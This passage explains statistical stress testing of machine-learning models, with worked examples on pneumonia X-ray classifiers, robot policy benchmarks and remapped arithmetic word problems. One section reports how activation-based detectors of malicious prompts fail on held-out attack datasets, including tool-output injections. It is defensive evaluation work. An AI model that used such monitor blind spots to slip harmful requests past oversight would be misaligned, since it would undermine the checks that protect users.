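Researchers turned to stress tests partly because ordinary tests cannot distinguish some models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described how one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ on stress tests, even if only the random seed changes. The colour and shape rules are a simple example, since they have the same risk where colour agreement is 0.75 and different risks elsewhere. Others have since applied stress tests to medical imaging and clinical prediction, according to *On Aligning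 Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025).

### Testing a pneumonia classifier

Suppose the group has a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and misses 10% of cases at its current hospital. The group will not accept a miss rate above 20% at any new one. Because pneumonia is rare, it uses the miss rate as the risk, so each domain consists of one hospital's pneumonia patients. False alarms need a separate test, since a classifier that always reports pneumonia misses nothing. The test could run as follows:

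1. State the uncertainty set. New hospitals may use any of three scanner models, and up to 40% of their patients may be over 80.
2. Search half of the available X-rays for a bad domain. The group tries 60 combinations of scanner, age mix and exposure setting, and picks the one with the highest miss rate.
3. Ask radiographers whether a hospital could really have those patients and settings.
4. Ask radiologists whether the labels are still correct.
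5. Fix the domain's definition and score the classifier on 400 fresh cases from it.
6. Report the result together with the search effort.

If the group lacks labelled images from one of the scanners, it can generate them. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to take an existing X-ray, infer the features specific to that patient, and redraw the image as if it came from another scanner. The model needs images from that scanner but no diagnoses.

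Suppose the classifier misses 120 of the 400 cases. The observed miss rate is 0.30, and subtracting Hoeffding's margin of 0.061 gives a lower bound of about 0.24. Wrong labels could account for some of these misses. If redrawing an image has erased the signs of pneumonia, the classifier is right to report none, but its answer is counted as a miss. Suppose radiologists read 100 randomly chosen generated images without knowing the labels, and see pneumonia in all of them. If 3% of the generated images had lost the signs of pneumonia, the chance of this result would be about 5%. The group can therefore subtract another 0.03 and report a lower bound of 0.21. The sampling margin and the label check can each fail 5% of the time, so the bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

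The report should also state how many combinations and restarts the search used, its computing time, and whether it found a failure planted to test it. The worst-case risk lies between 0.21 and the certificate, or between 0.21 and 1 if the group has no certificate. An average over the 60 combinations should not replace the worst result, as Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) argue in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*.

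### Reject, repair or test further

The right response depends on where the lower bound falls relative to the limit of 0.20:

| Misses in 400 cases | Lower bound after the label check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (30%) | 0.21 | Reject or repair |
| 92 (23%) | 0.14 | Label more cases from the same domain |
| 60 (15%) | 0.06 | Test the search itself |

In the first row, the classifier fails on a domain the group said it might meet. Rejection makes sense if another model does better on the same domains, or if the failures have no common cause. The group could also decide not to buy the scanner, in which case the classifier won't meet those domains and they can be removed from the set. If the images are generated, the group should check a few real ones from that scanner before it rejects the model for good.

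Repair makes sense if the failures have one cause that new data could fix. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, did this with a robot that picks up and places objects. They edited photographs of its workspace to show changes such as a new background or a person nearby, and predicted the failure rate from how unusual the edited images were, as measured by the robot's own network. They then collected demonstrations in the three conditions with the highest predicted failure rates. Retraining on these made the robot two to seven times as successful in those conditions, and two to five times as successful in conditions where they had collected no new demonstrations. A repaired model needs a new search because a different domain may now be its worst.

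In the second row, the observed rate is above the limit but the bound is below it. The two margins must add up to less than 0.03 to confirm a miss rate of 0.23. That takes about 3,700 fresh cases and a clean label check on 300 images.

In the third row, the search has found no failure. If it also missed the planted failure, the group should improve the search. If it found the planted failure, a supervised trial at one new hospital would be a reasonable next step, with labels collected from the start.

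### Comparing two models

One model can have a higher lower bound on worst-case risk than another just because the search for bad domains was more thorough. Suppose two models are equally fragile, with risks spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.40 across the possible domains. The highest risk found will average 0.325 for a model tested on three randomly chosen domains and 0.397 for one tested on 99, so the model tested more thoroughly will look worse by about 0.07 on average.

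Both models should therefore get the same number of candidates, restarts and hours of computing. A search may still work better on one model than on the other, as it did with the defences that made gradients vanish, so the analyst should also score both models on every bad domain found for either. In the example with colour and shape, a search against the colour rule might find a domain with colour agreement of 0.5, where the risks are 0.50 for colour and 0.25 for shape. A search against the shape rule might find the poorly lit site, where the risks are 0.20 for colour and 0.40 for shape. Using either domain alone would make the targeted rule look too weak relative to the other. Across both domains, the highest risk is 0.50 for colour and 0.40 for shape.

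Matching the distance from the source data does not make two tests equally hard, as Mehra and colleagues' results showed.

### The gap left by the search

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, include the search's possible shortfall as an explicit term in their risk bound. Their method trains an image classifier on one source domain plus pictures from a text-to-image generator:

1. Generate 32 varied reference pictures of each class.
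2. Adjust the generator to produce pictures on which the current classifier has a high loss, with a penalty if the generator can no longer reconstruct the references well.
3. Stop adjusting, and draw 16 fresh pictures per class.
4. Train the classifier on these and the source data, then return to step 2, for eight rounds in all.

Without the penalty in step 2, the search would raise the loss by producing distorted textures or pictures of the wrong object. The penalty restricts the generator as a whole but does not check each picture, so some labels may still be wrong.

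For equally common classes, the bound has the form

target risk ≤ measured risk on generated pictures + search gap + coverage gap + sampling error.

The search gap is the difference between the highest risk on any distribution that the penalty allows and the risk on the distribution the search found. The coverage gap accounts for targets outside the set of allowed distributions, and is proportional to their distance from it. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the measured risk is 0.30 and the sampling error is 0.05. With a search gap of 0.15 and a coverage gap of 0.10, the target risk could be as high as 0.60. An analyst can calculate the measured risk and the sampling error, but not the two gaps, because the search gap contains the unknown worst-case risk and the coverage gap depends on an unseen target. The inequality therefore shows what a stress test leaves out, but can't be used to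 certify the target risk.

The bound applies to the classifier that guided the search. After step 4, the classifier has trained on those pictures, so its low loss on them is weak evidence of how it performs in the worst case.

When used for training, PAPT++ raised average accuracy on unseen domains from 72.7% to 73.4% on PACS and from 62.0% to 65.4% on OfficeHome, compared with an earlier version that did not search for high losses. Accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.1% in the hardest PACS case, where photographs were the only source.

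### Robots under static and runtime changes

Stress tests can also use a fixed list of changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies 42 changes to 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. Of these changes, 22, such as a different camera position, stay the same throughout a task. The other 20 happen during the task, for example when the target object moves while the robot is reaching for it. Reviewers watched 19,776 videos over six rounds to check that each changed task still made sense and was physically possible. They corrected or removed the faulty tasks, which left 1,648.

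The benchmark compared 17 robot policies, the programs that turn images and instructions into movements, on eight tasks set aside for testing. Average success fell by 32 percentage points under static changes and 26.5 under runtime changes. The table gives success rates for five of the policies, with the lowest average for any of six categories of change:

| Policy | No change | Static, average | Static, lowest category | Runtime, average | Runtime, lowest category |
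|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 35.7% | 81.8% | 59.3% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 2.8% | 70.1% | 43.6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 0.0% | 76.9% | 58.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.0% | 61.2% | 42.1% | 66.0% | 41.7% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 73.8% | 58.1% |

MolmoAct2 has the best static average of all 17 policies, but it never succeeded under the static change to how the robot executes its actions. Category averages also mask failures. LingBot-VA's lowest static category average is 35.7%, but its success rate with a changed camera was only 6.3%. It succeeded 60.8% of the time when the camera changed during the task, so a static test may poorly predict performance when the same change happens at runtime.

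Combined changes had a much larger effect. Five policies succeeded between 70% and 99% of the time under each of two static changes alone, but only 9% to 13% of the time under both. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* treats this as a collapse in robustness, but the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible. A policy that always succeeded at one of the eight test tasks and always failed at the rest would score 12.5%, and all five policies scored close to that despite being very different. The 1,648 reviewed tasks each had a single change, so the combined tasks need to be checked separately, for example by having a person complete them by remote control.

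### New numbers in arithmetic problems

Labels are easier to keep correct in arithmetic, because a program can recompute the answer. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in school word problems but not the reasoning. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, so the answer is 72. In the new version, she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, so the answer is 36. A language model turns each problem into a formula, which must reproduce the original answer before the program uses it on new numbers. The model also lists the phrases to change, and ordinary code replaces them. A final automatic audit rejects problems with leftover numbers or garbled wording.

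Barker and colleagues took problems that the language model GPT-OSS had answered correctly and tested three models on new versions of them. All three models scored above 96% on two sets of short, regular problems. On GSM8K, which has longer and more varied problems, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and Gemma4 74.2%.

They report these as falls of 12, 19 and 26 points from a starting score of 100%, but only GPT-OSS started at 100%. Gemma4 answered 1,627 of the original GSM8K problems correctly, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the problems that survived the audit are typical of those 1,885, Gemma4's score fell by at most about 12 points. The same calculation gives a fall of at most about 7 points for DeepSeek-R1. Even the figure for GPT-OSS may be too high, because a model that sometimes makes random mistakes would also score below 100% on a second attempt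 at the original problems. Running all three models again on the original wording would provide the missing baseline.

The audit kept only 732 of the 1,885 GSM8K problems, so the results apply only to problems that are easy to convert. The method also does not search for the numbers that cause the most errors. A search over many versions of each problem could find a higher error rate, but the models would then have to be scored on fresh problems.

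### The worst held-out dataset

A developer with several source datasets can hold out each one in turn, train on the rest, and report the worst result. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The data were 105,000 prompts in 17 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when all the datasets were in both the training and test data, but fell to 0.912 when each was held out in turn. The worst result was on HarmBench, where the classifier caught only 42.8% of 400 harmful requests.

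If we treat the 400 requests as a random sample and correct for picking the worst of 17 datasets, the margin is 0.085. The classifier trained without HarmBench therefore has a worst-case miss rate of at least 0.49, if the uncertainty set includes requests like these. The bound does not apply to a final classifier trained on all 17 datasets, because each held-out test evaluates a different classifier. It measures how well the training procedure generalises to a new kind of dataset.

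Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising the source. Fomin tried seven standard remedies on the classifiers, and none improved overall accuracy on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 points. Results also varied between language models. Classifiers using activations from Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the prompts in one dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs, while those using activations from Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

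*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found a much smaller gap for a model that checks whether web agents follow policies. Its accuracy was about 93% on familiar domains and averaged 90.8% on held-out ones. The gap may be smaller because the task transfers more easily or because the domains are more alike. Fomin warns that holding out a dataset understates the problem if all the datasets come from similar methods. Such a test also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the classifier.

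### Training to the test

Once a stress test is public, developers can train on its changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested one policy, OpenVLA-OFT+, that had been trained on the changes from an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. This training gave it no overall advantage under the changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Its average success was 59.2% under static changes and 63.8% under runtime changes, compared with 58.9% and 64.6% for the ordinary version, OpenVLA-OFT.

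Training on the changes used in a test can also bring real improvement. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models, which score a language model's answers, by altering the text in ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some leading reward models then did worse than random guessing. Training them to give paraphrases similar scores helped with other kinds of alteration too, and roughly halved the accuracy loss on one difficult set of conversations.

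To tell the two outcomes apart, developers need to hold out whole types of change, not just examples. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* retrained π0.5 on five types of change and raised its success rate from 47.9% to 70.1% on tasks left out of that training. But the test used the same five types, and obstacles in the robot's path accounted for more than two thirds of the gain. The average gain on the other four types was about 9 points. A stricter test would leave obstacles out of training and then add them. The final test should also include domains the developers have not seen, and any domain they use for repairs should move to the training data.

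### Do stress tests predict real failures?

Stammel and colleagues compared their generated images with real ones. They trained classifiers on X-rays from one scanner or one sex, and measured how performance changed on generated images and on real images from the other group. They did the same for three new scanners in mammography. As a baseline, they used five simple alterations such as blur and extra contrast. The table shows how closely the changes on test images followed the real ones:

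| Shift | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Right direction, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

The generated images were much better at predicting whether a shift would do harm. They predicted the amount of harm less well, and understated the damage from one mammography scanner in particular. They may also be poor at ranking classifiers. Performance fell on one X-ray scanner and rose on the other, which by itself produces a high correlation across the 18 classifiers. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, was 0.49. A test that separated the two scanners perfectly but ranked the nine classifiers on each at random would average 0.53.

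The generator's training data also included images from every scanner in the test, so these results do not cover new scanners. Stammel and colleagues leave evaluation by radiologists to future work.

Simple alterations can still be useful in other settings. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, using 15 artificial corruptions and real photographs taken at night and in bad weather. A model's average score on the corruptions correlated at 0.76 with its score on the real photographs, and its worst score correlated slightly more strongly. But a corruption that sounds realistic may be a poor substitute for the real condition. The correlation between scores was 0.87 for artificial and real snow, 0.35 for artificial and real fog, and 0.27 for artificial brightness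 changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

Methods that estimate accuracy without labels show a similar pattern. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten of them on 29 datasets. Many ranked models well on artificial corruptions, but fewer than half worked well when the shift came from how people collected the images. Almost all succeeded on a dataset with six varied kinds of background, so the complexity of the shift alone does not explain the difference.

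Majumdar and colleagues checked their predictions for robots in more than 500 physical trials under twelve conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would do more harm than having a person stand nearby. The new height cut success from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference. An average error of 0.19 is small enough to detect a drop that large, but too large to determine whether a robot meets a limit.

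Evidence conflicts on how well simulated trials predict real robot performance. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a video model to simulate trials of eight policies, and its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with results on real robots. The rankings were also nearly identical, so one unusually bad policy cannot explain the agreement. *AnyRank* (2026) used a different set of simulated trials for policies from the same real-world benchmark. Its correlation was high only with one outlier included, and the simulation gave little help in ranking the other policies. The difference may be partly due to the choice of trials, since *AnyRank* used 40 random scenes and *RoboWorld* found that more trials in more varied scenes improved the agreement.

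Most of these studies test changes chosen in advance, so they give little evidence on whether the worst domain found by a search predicts the worst failure in use. Agnihotri and colleagues come closest, since they take each model's worst score across a set of corruptions, but that set has only 15. To test a search directly, researchers would have to record the domains it finds before a model goes into use, then compare them with the sites where the model later does worst.
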